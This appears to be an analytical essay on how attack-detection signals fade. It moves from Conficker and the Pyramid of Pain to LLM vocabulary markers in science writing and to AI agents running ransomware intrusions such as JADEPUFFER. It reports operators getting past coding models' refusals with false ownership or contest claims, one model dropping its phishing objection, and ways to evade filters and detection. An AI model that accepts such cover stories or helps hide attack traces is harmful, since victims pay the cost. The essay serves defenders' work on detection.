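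A blocklist of known bad fingerprints is useless against a program like this, but Akamai could still recognise the traffic. Few software packages can open encrypted connections, and each lets its user change only some details. Akamai used the details that stayed constant to conclude, with high confidence, that the shuffling came from a tool written in Java. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and Akamai doesn't say how much of the traffic it caught. Still, shuffling has an obvious weakness, because ordinary browsers don't do it. Several fingerprints each appeared in a large share of honest traffic, and an attacker who copied one of them exactly would have been harder to spot than an attacker who invented a new fingerprint every time.

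### Bianco's Pyramid of Pain

In March 2013, the security analyst David Bianco published a blog post introducing the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks signals by how much trouble an attacker has changing them. He developed the idea six days later in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). Bianco complained that defenders were using the wrong signals. The security company Mandiant had just published a detailed report on a Chinese hacking group, and people were sharing its list of domains but paying much less attention to an appendix describing how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved.

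From bottom to top, the levels are as follows (Bianco added hashes in 2014).

| Signal | What the attacker has to do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| File hash | Make any change to the file |
| Internet address | Switch to another, which some proxy services do automatically |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, and perhaps wait a day or two |
| Artifacts, the distinctive marks a tool leaves in traffic or on a machine | Work out what gave the tool away, then fix it |
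| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker works | Learn new ways of working, or give up |

The ranking was still in use in 2023, when the Center for Threat-Informed Defense based a method for building detection rules on it (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024, *Summiting the Pyramid*).

File hashes fit their place at the bottom of the pyramid very well, but Conficker's domains fit less neatly. Switching to a new domain takes an attacker little effort, as the pyramid suggests, but Conficker's author had to rewrite much of the worm to get from 250 names to 50,000. After that, adding names to the list took the author no effort, while defenders had to deal with every one of them. The diagram ranks only the attacker's trouble, though Bianco points out in the second post that tracking addresses takes defenders a lot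 of effort and attackers can replace them for free.

Akamai's fingerprints are a bigger problem for the ranking. They are artifacts, the level at which Bianco thought defenders would start to hurt the attacker. He allowed that the fix might be trivial, but he expected the attacker to need a new one for each detection. A tool that shuffles its greeting needs only one fix, after which every change is automatic. An artifact can therefore be as easy to change as a hash, and so can a comment in an AI-written payload.

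Attackers can sometimes quickly change even the techniques at the top of the pyramid. Conficker's author moved from central domains to direct exchange between infected machines, a change in the botnet's basic technique. The first step, in B++, appeared less than two weeks after the Atlanta meeting, so unless the work had started earlier, a skilled programmer needed less than two weeks to begin the change. Bianco's reasoning still holds for attackers who buy their tools, because they would have to wait for someone else to make such a change.

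### Detection that weakens without an opponent

Detection rates can fall even when attackers don't change their malware. A set of signatures based on network traffic identified 92% of the downloads from three services that installed malware for a fee in August 2010, 86% in September and 77% in October. Some of the malware had probably changed its behaviour, but the services also took on new customers with different malware, which the signatures had never covered.

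Machine-learning classifiers age in a similar way. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) re-examined three published malware classifiers using about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Papers in this field had reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But many of those tests mixed old and new apps, so a classifier could learn from malware that appeared later than the apps in the test. When the researchers trained the classifiers only on older apps and tested them on newer ones, the scores were lower and tended to fall further as the time gap grew.

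The experiment can't separate deliberate evasion from ordinary change, such as new versions of Android, new programming libraries and new kinds of malware. But these classifiers were research projects that protected few real phones, so malware writers had little reason to study them, and most of the decline probably came from ordinary change. A defender who saw the same decline in a commercial product might easily blame clever attackers.

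### What attackers couldn't easily change

Some features of Conficker stayed the same because the worm needed them to spread. Porras and colleagues found that the data it sent to break into a computer differed from one attempt to the next, even from the same infected machine. A signature copied from one attempt could therefore miss the next. So they ran the attack code in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and counted the steps it took. Version A always took between 84,195 and 84,231 steps, and version B between 85,047 and 85,083. These ranges are narrow and don't overlap, so the step count could tell the two versions apart even though the bytes varied.

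As with web links in spam, a feature that attacks need is weak evidence of an attack if legitimate programs need it too. For example, Piscitello observed in 2010 that botnet writers still preferred domain names to fixed addresses, even after the fight over Conficker, but legitimate programs also look up domain names, so a lookup alone is no evidence of an attack. Breaking in through a particular Windows flaw is stronger evidence, because the attack depends on it and no legitimate program does it. An attacker can avoid being caught that way only by finding another way in.

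Attackers also leave clues that they could have removed. Conficker's author wrote the date 1 April 2009 into version C, which gave defenders four weeks to prepare for the new list. Bianco mentions attackers who leave their names in the text a tool sends to identify itself to websites.

Old signals can stay useful longest against malware that its author can no longer update. A year after Conficker appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B, although a patch predated the outbreak and Microsoft had released a removal tool in January 2009. Those machines kept contacting the domain names that researchers had learned to predict in the worm's first weeks. Version C, designed to escape domain blocking, fell from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

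## Words that gave away AI-written text

When researchers asked ChatGPT to polish their papers, it tended to add words such as "delve" that they had not chosen themselves, much as a model adds comments to the malicious code it writes. In contrast, spammers wrote their own messages, and Conficker's author chose how many domains the worm would use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers publicly named some of the words it overused in March and April 2024. Because scientific papers are dated, we can compare the use of those words before and after people knew about them.

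### Counting excess words

Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applied this method to word frequencies. It used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

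For each word, let *p* be the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it. The expected share, *q*, continues the trend between 2021 and 2022 for two more years, or stays at the 2022 level if the word was in decline:

*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

The researchers left 2023 out of the calculation because ChatGPT could already have affected it. They then used the ratio *p*/*q* to highlight rare words and the gap *p* − *q* to highlight common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times. Among common words, "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its expected share and "crucial" 3.7 points above.

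In 2024, 454 words were well above their expected share. The previous record was 190, in 2021, when nearly all the excess words had to do with Covid. Of the 2024 words, 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that would fit a paper on any subject. Language models seem to be the only plausible explanation for so many of these words becoming popular at once.

Many abstracts edited by a model contain no "delves", so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. The share was 13.6 percentage points above expectation for a list of 291 rarer style words, and 13.4 points above for a list of ten common words. They concluded that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model. The figure was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, though native English speakers may simply have been better at noticing and removing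 the odd words.

A rare word is much stronger evidence that a model helped write a particular paper than a common word is. If language models caused the whole 28-fold rise in "delves", then 27 of every 28 abstracts with the word, or 96%, would not otherwise have contained it. A more common marker is "these", which *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. By the same reasoning, only about a third of the abstracts with "these" owe it to a model. A reviewer therefore has some reason to suspect a paper because it contains "delves", but not because it contains "these". However, authors could recognise "delves" as easily as reviewers could.

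### What happened once the words were public

One of the studies from spring 2024 highlighted "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" in scientific papers. Another listed six words from peer reviews at AI conferences, including "commendable" and "meticulous". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked these words month by month in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The words began to decline in April 2024, within weeks of being named. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of that year.

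"Significant" and "additionally" kept rising until the data ended in December 2024, although Geng and Trotta had named both as ChatGPT favourites in spring 2024. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept falling. Geng and Trotta suggest that nobody becomes suspicious of such ordinary words. They also point out that fewer people had read their paper, which had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 58 and 87 for the two studies with better-known lists. Either reason could be right, because the less publicised words were also the more common ones.

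Journals take months to review and publish a paper, so the change reached them later. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. Thirty of the terms became less common between 2024 and 2025. For some of these terms, the table shows the share of articles that contained each one.

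| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulously | 0.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Publicity didn't get rid of every conspicuous word. "Delve" lost more than half its share in a year but was still about four times as common as in 2022. "Pivotal", which was on one of the well-known lists, didn't fall, and "underscore" nearly doubled.

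Words that fell back were also a small minority. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 14,484 words in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They found 796 words that surged after 2022 and only 71 that rose and then dropped, among them "delve", "realm" and "intricate". Some of the 796 may drop later.

### Did the authors change, or the models?

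Authors could have deleted the words themselves or told the model not to use them. Newer models could also have stopped producing the words without authors doing anything.

The timing suggests that authors started the decline. Some researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta note that the words were already becoming less common in April. They argue that a drop caused by a new model would have come later.

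*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended with data up to April 2026) tested how several OpenAI models revised texts written before ChatGPT. "Delve" was at or near the top of the words the early models favoured, but GPT-5 favoured it much less. Later versions even removed the word when they edited a text, making it rarer than in human writing. An author who switched to one of them could have got rid of "delve" without trying to.

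Changes in the models can also explain why "underscore" was used so much. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that GPT-4o mini used "delve" less than GPT-3.5 did and "underscore" much more.

Unscripted conversation can show which words people choose themselves, since no model supplies them. Yakura and colleagues transcribed more than 800,000 podcast episodes and estimated how often speakers would have used "delve" without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, use was about 44% above that level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects, it fell to 35% below, with a margin of error from 7% to 57%. If people had only been picking up the word from ChatGPT less often, its use should have returned to the expected level. The fall below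 that level suggests that some speakers were avoiding the word.

It is much harder to tell whether authors deleted the words or gave the model different instructions. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The words became rarer but didn't vanish, so instructions could account for part of the decline. A finished paper looks the same either way. These studies didn't have saved drafts, which would show which words an author had cut, or OpenAI's chat records, which would show how many users had asked the model to leave them out.

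The most likely explanation is that authors caused the first drop in spring 2024, by one method or the other, and that new models caused a growing share of the decline after that.

### The signals that kept growing

While "delve" was falling, the combined evidence of AI use went on rising. Holzwarth and colleagues applied the 379 style words from the earlier study to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, using a tighter version of the calculation. Suppose that a model helped with a share β of all papers, and that a share *m* of those papers contain a given marker. With *p* and *q* as before,

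*p* = (1 − β)*q* + β*m*, so β = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*)

*m* is unknown but can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). For "these", that gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If the marker is "at least one word from a long list", *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true figure. By this method, the share of abstracts with signs of AI help went from 31% in 2024 to 68% in December 2025. For whole papers it reached 89%. These figures depend on a trend line that ends in 2022, and by 2025 people may have picked up some of the words in their own writing or begun to avoid them.

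Grammar and plain vocabulary have shifted too. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied 638,937 preprints dated up to April 2026. Use of "delve" and "insight" rose and then fell, but "across" kept becoming more common, words kept getting longer, and sentences came to have fewer nested clauses. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the share of abstracts containing a plain Korean verb meaning "look into" fell from 6.8% in 2020 to 1.3% in 2026.

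The absence of words like this one may be especially hard to hide. Gray (2025) points out in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that an author can search for a suspicious word and replace it, but would find it harder to add missing words naturally.

These measures last partly because researchers keep updating them. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies Kobak and colleagues' method to engineering abstracts and gets 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. But it selects new words for each year, so a list fixed in 2024 might have shown a smaller rise.

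A detector that nobody updates can suddenly fail when a new model is released. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They trained detectors to recognise the rewrites from the overall pattern of the text, and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Then they tested how well a detector trained only on a company's earlier models recognised rewrites by its next one.

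For 18 of 20 new versions, the detector caught at least 85% of the rewrites. It caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The vocabulary of these two versions differed most from their predecessors'. Nobody had told either model to evade detection. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, so its text was still recognisable, but a defender would have needed samples of it first. Pangram, a commercial detector, missed 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

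### What the authors had to lose

The history of "delve" shows that an obvious marker can start to fade within weeks of publicity and lose half its share in published work within about a year, while less obvious patterns persist at least until the next big change of model. This history is an uncertain guide to how attackers will behave, because most of these authors were not criminals. Many publishers allowed them to use AI if they disclosed it, and in 2024 an author whose overuse of "delve" was noticed faced little more than embarrassment. (The penalties have since grown. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one category of submissions and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review.) Someone running an extortion attack has much more to lose from being noticed, and so has more reason to remove a telltale sign quickly.

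On the other hand, authors usually read a paper before they put their names on it, so they had a chance to notice the word and cut it. An operator may never look at the comments in code that an agent writes and runs within seconds. The operator could easily remove them, but would first have to know they were there.

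## JADEPUFFER before and after its narration was published

On 1 July 2026, Sysdig described the JADEPUFFER attack on its website and said that an attacking agent's comments might give it away. The same operator attacked again within about two weeks, and Sysdig recorded that attack too. Comparing the two attacks could show whether publicity led the operator's agent to narrate less. But narration also varies between attacks for other reasons, as two intrusions that Sysdig recorded in May show.

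### Two intrusions in May

On 10 May, an attacker broke into a server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a web browser. The attacker found cloud credentials there, used them to get a login key for a second server, and used that server to copy an internal database. The final stage took 113 seconds. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, called this the first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig had captured and gave four reasons to think a language model was composing the commands as it went.

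One reason was a remark in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", at the top of a block of commands. Clark argued that a script written in advance wouldn't contain such a remark, and that nobody could have typed it while running sessions from six internet addresses less than a second apart. The second argument is weak, because the same report also gives a pace of one block of commands every ten seconds, which a person pasting from notes might manage.

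Clark's other reasons didn't depend on anything the agent said about its plans. The agent guessed what the database contained, although nothing on the server identified the application that used it. It put dividers between results and limited how much output came back, which helps a program that can read only a limited amount at once. It also picked passwords and names out of earlier results and used them in later commands.

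The Chinese remark barely counts as narrated intent, since it didn't show what the attacker wanted. Clark's advice in May was to watch for actions such as reading credentials or copying a database, because an agent writes new commands for every target and a known operator's habits would soon stop being a useful guide. Clark didn't recommend looking for remarks like the Chinese one.

On 29 May, three days after that report came out, Sysdig recorded another attack through the same marimo flaw. This agent broke out of its container, the closed-off environment running the application, and copied passwords and keys from the wider system. It used dividers too, and it tested its method of delivering code with a few harmless words before sending any real code. But *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports no remarks about plans or targets. A few short notes appear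 beside the published commands, but it is unclear whether the agent or Sysdig's analysts wrote them.

The best evidence of an AI in this attack came from text that Sysdig had planted. An error message on the server mentioned another address, which the agent then requested. Clark explained the method in August on Microsoft's threat-intelligence podcast. Sysdig hides the location of a file or page in a paragraph of ordinary prose, sometimes in a rare language, and encodes the paragraph. A conventional program can't find the location by searching for a pattern, so a visitor who promptly goes there has almost certainly used a language model to read the text.

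This test would be harder for an operator to defeat than a search for comments, because an agent has to read the output of the machine it is attacking. The operator could warn the agent about planted text, but the agent would still have to decide which text to distrust. Defenders would learn less from the test than from narration, though, because it can show that a language model is at work but not what the attacker's aims are.

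### The first JADEPUFFER attack

The JADEPUFFER attack took place in late June, according to *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (Kapko, 2026). The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched that machine for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate production server with a database and a service that stored settings for other programs. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and entire databases, and left a ransom demand in a new table. Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads. Morin later said the agent destroyed the production database about 30 minutes after the extortion stage began.

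Clark gave four lines of evidence that an AI had run the attack. The first was the narration. A comment above one list read "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI is return on investment), and later in the same script the agent wrote that one more database should be dropped because it was the largest. Unlike in the Chinese remark in May, the agent explained in these lines why it had chosen particular targets.

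The second was how quickly the agent corrected its mistakes. It had created an administrator account for itself, but its login failed at 19:34:36. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it sent a 15-line script that deleted the faulty account and created it again by a different method. The next login worked. Later, when the server rejected a command to delete a database, the agent's next script dealt with the specific reason for the rejection. These corrections fitted the errors, whereas a script written to try everything twice would only have repeated the failed steps.

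Clark's third line of evidence was that the agent had understood planted text in sessions weeks apart, including the second May attack. The fourth was the Bitcoin address in the ransom demand. It is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet that had received about 46 bitcoin. Clark couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the operator controlled the wallet, so the address adds little to the case.

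The corrections and the response to planted text would have been convincing evidence of an agent even without the narration. If an operator removed every comment, a defender with records this good could still recognise an agent but would know less about how it chose what to destroy.

### Where the narration was wrong

The agent called the databases "high-ROI" in the same comment where it made the unsupported claim of a backup. The address of the server that supposedly held the backup appeared nowhere else in the captured payloads, and Clark warned readers that the claim was only the agent's assertion.

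The claim spread anyway. Sysdig's list of technical details for defenders labels the address as a server for stolen data. In an interview a few days later, Clark listed "the staging server used for the stolen data" among the infrastructure a human had set up, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reprints part of a TechCrunch article. Perhaps Clark had learned more by then. If not, an unsupported comment had become part of the accepted story within a week, repeated by people who had already pointed out the problem.

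The ransom demand was unreliable too. According to the demand, the attacker had encrypted customer data as well as configurations, but the encryption script that Sysdig published covered only configurations. The demand also listed a stronger form of encryption than the database uses by default. The script displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so Sysdig concluded that paying the ransom could not have recovered the configurations.

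Even the accurate comments explained only part of the attack. In the same interview, Clark said that a human had chosen the victim and that someone had stolen the database credentials in an earlier break-in and supplied them to the operation. The 1 July report had described the credentials' origin as unknown. The agent's comments gave its reasons for choosing among the databases on the server, but the operator's reasons for picking that server don't appear in any of the published text.

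Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought many reports had lost sight of the human operator. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator, but journalists were using it for the agent. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Walton as saying that the operator looked like an amateur who had failed to keep the decryption keys or supply a Bitcoin address. On the address, Walton assumed an answer to a question Clark had left open, but his point about the keys is hard to dispute. ZeroFox, another security company, also considered autonomous agents' payloads unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work.

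### The return with ENCFORGE

The operator soon fixed the problem with the keys. On 20 July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported a second attack on the same Langflow machine, this time with a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE. The program looks for about 180 file types, including many that hold AI models and their training data. A company that loses a model without a backup must retrain it, which Sysdig estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000.

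The agent tried and failed to download ENCFORGE to the machine, then built a way to run the program outside the container. Sysdig's timeline lists seven versions of five scripts over about five and a half minutes, each version correcting a fault in the one before. Clark based the argument that this was an agent on the change of plan and the rapid corrections. The machine turned out to have no AI models on it.

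| | First attack, late June | Second attack, by mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Means of encryption | Short scripts and the database's own encryption function | ENCFORGE, a compiled program |
| Could the operator restore the data? | No, because the script never saved the key | Yes, with a private key that matches one built into the program |
| What the attack aimed to encrypt | Configurations on one server | About 180 types of file across a whole machine |
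| Comments in the published scripts | Mostly labels for steps | Labels for steps |
| Published reasons for choosing a target | Two lines about the value and size of databases | None |
| Other readable text | Progress messages and a ransom demand | Progress messages, help text and a ransom demand |
| Main evidence for an agent | Narration, quick corrections and response to planted text | Quick corrections and a change of plan |
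| Contact address for the ransom | An email address | The same email address |

Sysdig's own comparison covers the tools and targets but not the comments, and Clark never claims that the narration stopped. The second report has no remarks like the ones about valuable databases, but a reader would notice this only by comparing it with the first.

Much readable text survived. The final script numbers and labels its four steps. ENCFORGE's help text describes how the program encrypts files and gives two AI file formats as examples of what a user might add to its list. Clark took those examples as a sign that the developer had AI companies in mind as targets.

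Sysdig also wrote a detection rule that looks for text inside ENCFORGE, such as a progress message about disabling recovery and a sentence from the ransom demand. The rule is a byte signature that works only on the unpacked file, because the operator had compressed the program with the packer UPX, which Conficker's author also used. The operator could also evade the rule by rewording the messages and recompiling the program.

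### Did publication cause the change?

The changes after Sysdig's report are consistent with the operator having read it. Sysdig announced that narration was useful to defenders, and the most revealing kind was missing from the next attack. ENCFORGE also corrected the encryption key fault that Sysdig had pointed out. However, the operator could have noticed that fault without Sysdig's help, because anyone who wants to sell victims their data back needs a working key.

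The operator's other choices make it unlikely that they had studied the report. They returned to the machine where Sysdig had recorded the first attack. It still had the flaw that Sysdig had told everyone to fix, and Sysdig had planted text on it, so it was probably a decoy. An operator who read the report would have recognised the attack as their own and realised that someone was watching. The operator also reused the email address and internet address that Sysdig had published. Either would have been easy to change, and both are more obvious giveaways than a comment in a script.

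There are mundane explanations for some of this. The operator may have kept the email address so that earlier victims could still write to it, and the agent may have returned to the machine because it was on a list that nobody had checked. But in that case the operator was paying little attention and is unlikely to have gone through the agent's code removing remarks about databases.

The change of tools could have removed much of the narration by itself. Compiling a program discards the comments in its source code, so even if an AI had explained every line of ENCFORGE, none of those comments would have reached the victim. ENCFORGE also left the agent with fewer decisions to explain. In June the agent had to choose which databases to delete, and its remarks about value and size came from that stage. The program used in July already had its list of file types built in, and the agent's main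 problem was getting it to run.

The operator had good reasons to want a compiled program like ENCFORGE, which could encrypt files across a whole machine, keep the key recoverable and label each victim's machine for tracking. Clark thought the changes were consistent with an operator investing in reusable tools.

It is also unclear how long the operator had to react. Sysdig's first report is dated 1 July, and a monthly Sysdig briefing lists it under the same date. The second report gives 1 July in its second paragraph, but a sentence in the next paragraph appears to date the publication to 3 July. With one more comma, that sentence would instead mean that the operator returned on 3 July. Sysdig gives no other date for the second attack, though its detection rule is dated 15 July. The operator therefore had two weeks at most, and possibly only two days.

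ENCFORGE has a companion program for making keys and includes code for both Windows and Linux, so its developer may well have started before the first report appeared. But a coding agent could probably have produced it in a few days. Clark suspected the operator had used AI to write ENCFORGE but said this is very hard to tell from a compiled program written in the Go language.

In the second attack, the operator, the agent or both took some trouble to avoid automatic filters. The agent sent its first script one line at a time, which kept each request from looking dangerous to a filter, and then switched to sending whole scripts in encoded form. The operator's server also held a copy of Python with a lookalike character in its name, a known way to evade a search for that name. Yet the scripts still had their step labels, even though removing them would have been simpler than setting up any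 of these measures.

Clark said on the podcast that asking a language model to be stealthy makes it more likely to refuse. This may discourage some kinds of evasion, but an operator can simply ask for code without comments, as plenty of honest programmers do, and never mention stealth.

### How much the published excerpts can show

The contrast between the attacks also depends on which code Sysdig chose to print. In the excerpts from the first attack, only two lines, both from one script, give a reason for picking a target. Nearly all the other comments label steps, much like those in the second attack, so the visible change between June and July amounts to those two lines. Clark described the payloads as saturated with commentary, so there was presumably more in the hundreds that Sysdig didn't publish.

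A small sample could easily miss remarks like these. Suppose that in June one script in 20 gave a reason for choosing a target, and that the agent's habits didn't change at all. If each script were an independent draw, the chance of finding no such remark in seven July scripts would be

0.95^7 ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. Scripts from a single attack aren't independent, and Sysdig printed only one of the seven versions in full, so the true position is even less certain. A count of comments in every payload from both attacks would be much better evidence. Sysdig has the material to make one, but neither report includes it.

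The intrusions in May are a further reason for caution. On 26 May, Clark publicly listed a leaked planning remark as a sign of an AI agent. The attack three days later had no reported narration, and the one a month after that had the most of any. The May report is not a plausible cause of the increase. The attackers probably differed, and their models and instructions may have differed too. Such differences can evidently change the amount of narration at least as much as it changed between June and July.

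The model may also have changed between the two JADEPUFFER attacks. Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions or the agent's settings. Neither report identifies the model, so the attack code can't be compared with harmless code from the same model.

Almost all of the evidence comes from Sysdig, which sells products for detecting such attacks. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, another security company's online profile of JADEPUFFER, also attributes most of what is known about it to Sysdig's research. Sysdig's accounts are not always consistent. The ENCFORGE report calls the shared email address the strongest link between the attacks. In August, Clark mentioned the shared internet address, while Morin recalled an identical cryptocurrency wallet in both ransom demands. But the ENCFORGE demand that Sysdig published contains no wallet address and promises to send payment instructions by email.

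Publicity may still have had an effect. The operator could have heard about the report second-hand and told the agent to explain less, without changing anything else. But the new program and the different task are enough to explain what Sysdig published, and the operator's carelessness about everything else in the report is evidence against a deliberate response.

### After July

There seems to be no public report of a third JADEPUFFER attack. Clark and Morin mentioned only two on the podcast of 26 August, when Sysdig was tracking more than 100 agentic attackers. The operator may have stopped, or may have continued with a new email address and internet connection. Sysdig would then have had trouble recognising them and might have recorded the next attack under another name. A before-and-after comparison is therefore least likely to include an operator who learned from the reports.

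Defenders kept looking for narration. On the day of the podcast, *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) described AI-written comments and reasoning in payloads as increasingly reliable signals, citing the first JADEPUFFER attack as an example. The post appeared more than five weeks after Sysdig described a second attack in which that signal was much weaker. In late November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) still called agent-run attacks noisy. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also reported campaigns that left distinct traces, though an agent can be noisy without explaining its actions.

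## What other AI-run intrusions left behind

Sysdig's account of JADEPUFFER relies on text that an agent sent to the machines it was attacking. Other security companies have recovered text from other places, including attackers' own computers and malware that calls a language model while it runs. An operator could remove some of this text with almost no effort, but the attack can't work without the rest.

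### Comments in attack code

Researchers treated comments as a sign of AI authorship well before agents ran whole attacks. In the second quarter of 2024, HP's security team found a campaign that installed AsyncRAT, a tool for controlling other people's computers. Malware writers usually obscure their code and leave out comments. SecurityWeek reported that one of the campaign's scripts was neatly structured, with a comment on every important command. The Stack quoted HP's researchers as saying that the script's structure, comments and choice of names made it highly likely that the attackers had used generative AI.

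ReliaQuest's *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks* lists heavy commenting in short, simple code as one of many clues. Others include leftover formatting marks and calls to software libraries that don't exist. The guide notes that AI-written comments tend to explain what the code does rather than why. Most of these comments therefore suggest that an AI wrote the code but don't reveal what the attacker wanted.

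ReliaQuest, a security company, expects attackers to start removing the easiest clues, including comments, as more people learn about them. Trent disagrees, arguing that stripping comments systematically is hard to do without hurting the agent's performance. He gives no evidence, and an operator can wait until the model has written the code before removing the comments, which avoids the performance loss that Pan and colleagues measured.

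But the latest figures suggest that few operators try to hide such traces. On 24 November 2026, Dekel and Fakterman of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published a review of more than ten campaigns. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that the campaigns took place between July and September. In each one, attackers planted a web shell, a small program for controlling a web server remotely, and then handed control to an agent. The agents used section headers and overly descriptive comments in every campaign, and left visible notes on their reasoning in more than half.

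These campaigns took place in the three months after Sysdig advised defenders to use legible intent, so the advice didn't quickly eliminate narration. Narration may still have become less common, but there is no comparable count from before July to check this against. The high shares may also partly reflect how Unit 42 recognised the campaigns.

The headers may be harder to give up than the comments because, like the dividers in May's intrusions, they help the model keep its results separate.

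The agents' speed also revealed them. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a human was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. With a gap of 23.9 seconds after every command, the same work would have taken about 5.3 hours. A patient attacker could easily accept that delay, but it would be a bigger problem for one trying to finish before anyone responds.

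ReliaQuest thinks patterns across a whole campaign will last longer than clues in a single file. Its examples include 40 nearly identical payloads arriving within a short time and hundreds of web addresses built on the same template. An operator would have to change how the campaign works to hide these patterns. But the agents in Unit 42's review wrote new payloads as they went, so defenders may not find many identical ones to compare.

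### Chat logs on attackers' own computers

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which attackers also use, leave records of their conversations on the user's machine. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, described a collection of these records from attackers' machines. Talos called the collection significant but gave no total. The counts for individual cases range from two very long sessions, with more than 4,200 tool actions between them, to 64 sessions by one Portuguese-speaking operator. In another case, Talos recovered no conversations, only the operator's instruction files, tools and output.

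Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and searching for vulnerabilities. Some of the vulnerability research appeared to be legitimate. The results depended heavily on the operators' existing skills. Novices could produce harmful tools that worked but struggled to improve them, while skilled operators built elaborate systems for breaking in.

The models' safeguards gave little protection. Most operators simply claimed that they owned the target or had permission to test it. The logs often contain evidence against these claims, as in the cases below.

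| What the operator told the model | What else the records contained |
|---|---|
| The traffic tool was for testing protection on home networks | Complaints about bots not connecting, and signs that the operator controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| The email addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site | Lists that the operator elsewhere described as other audiences, including 20 million shoppers |
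| The work was for a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems | Attempts to get into live AI services and surveillance-camera platforms |
| The site or server was the operator's own | Password attacks on a shared server that the operator had acknowledged did not belong to the target |

In the email case, the model first objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection when the operator claimed they were former users. The lists' names pointed to other companies, but the model suggested they were just labels from an internal team, which the operator had never said.

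An agent that accepts a cover story may repeat it in its code comments, describing the attack to the victim as an authorised test. Operators who lie to get past a model's safeguards could therefore keep their real intent out of the comments without meaning to. Talos didn't compare the conversations with the code that reached victims, so nobody knows how often this happens.

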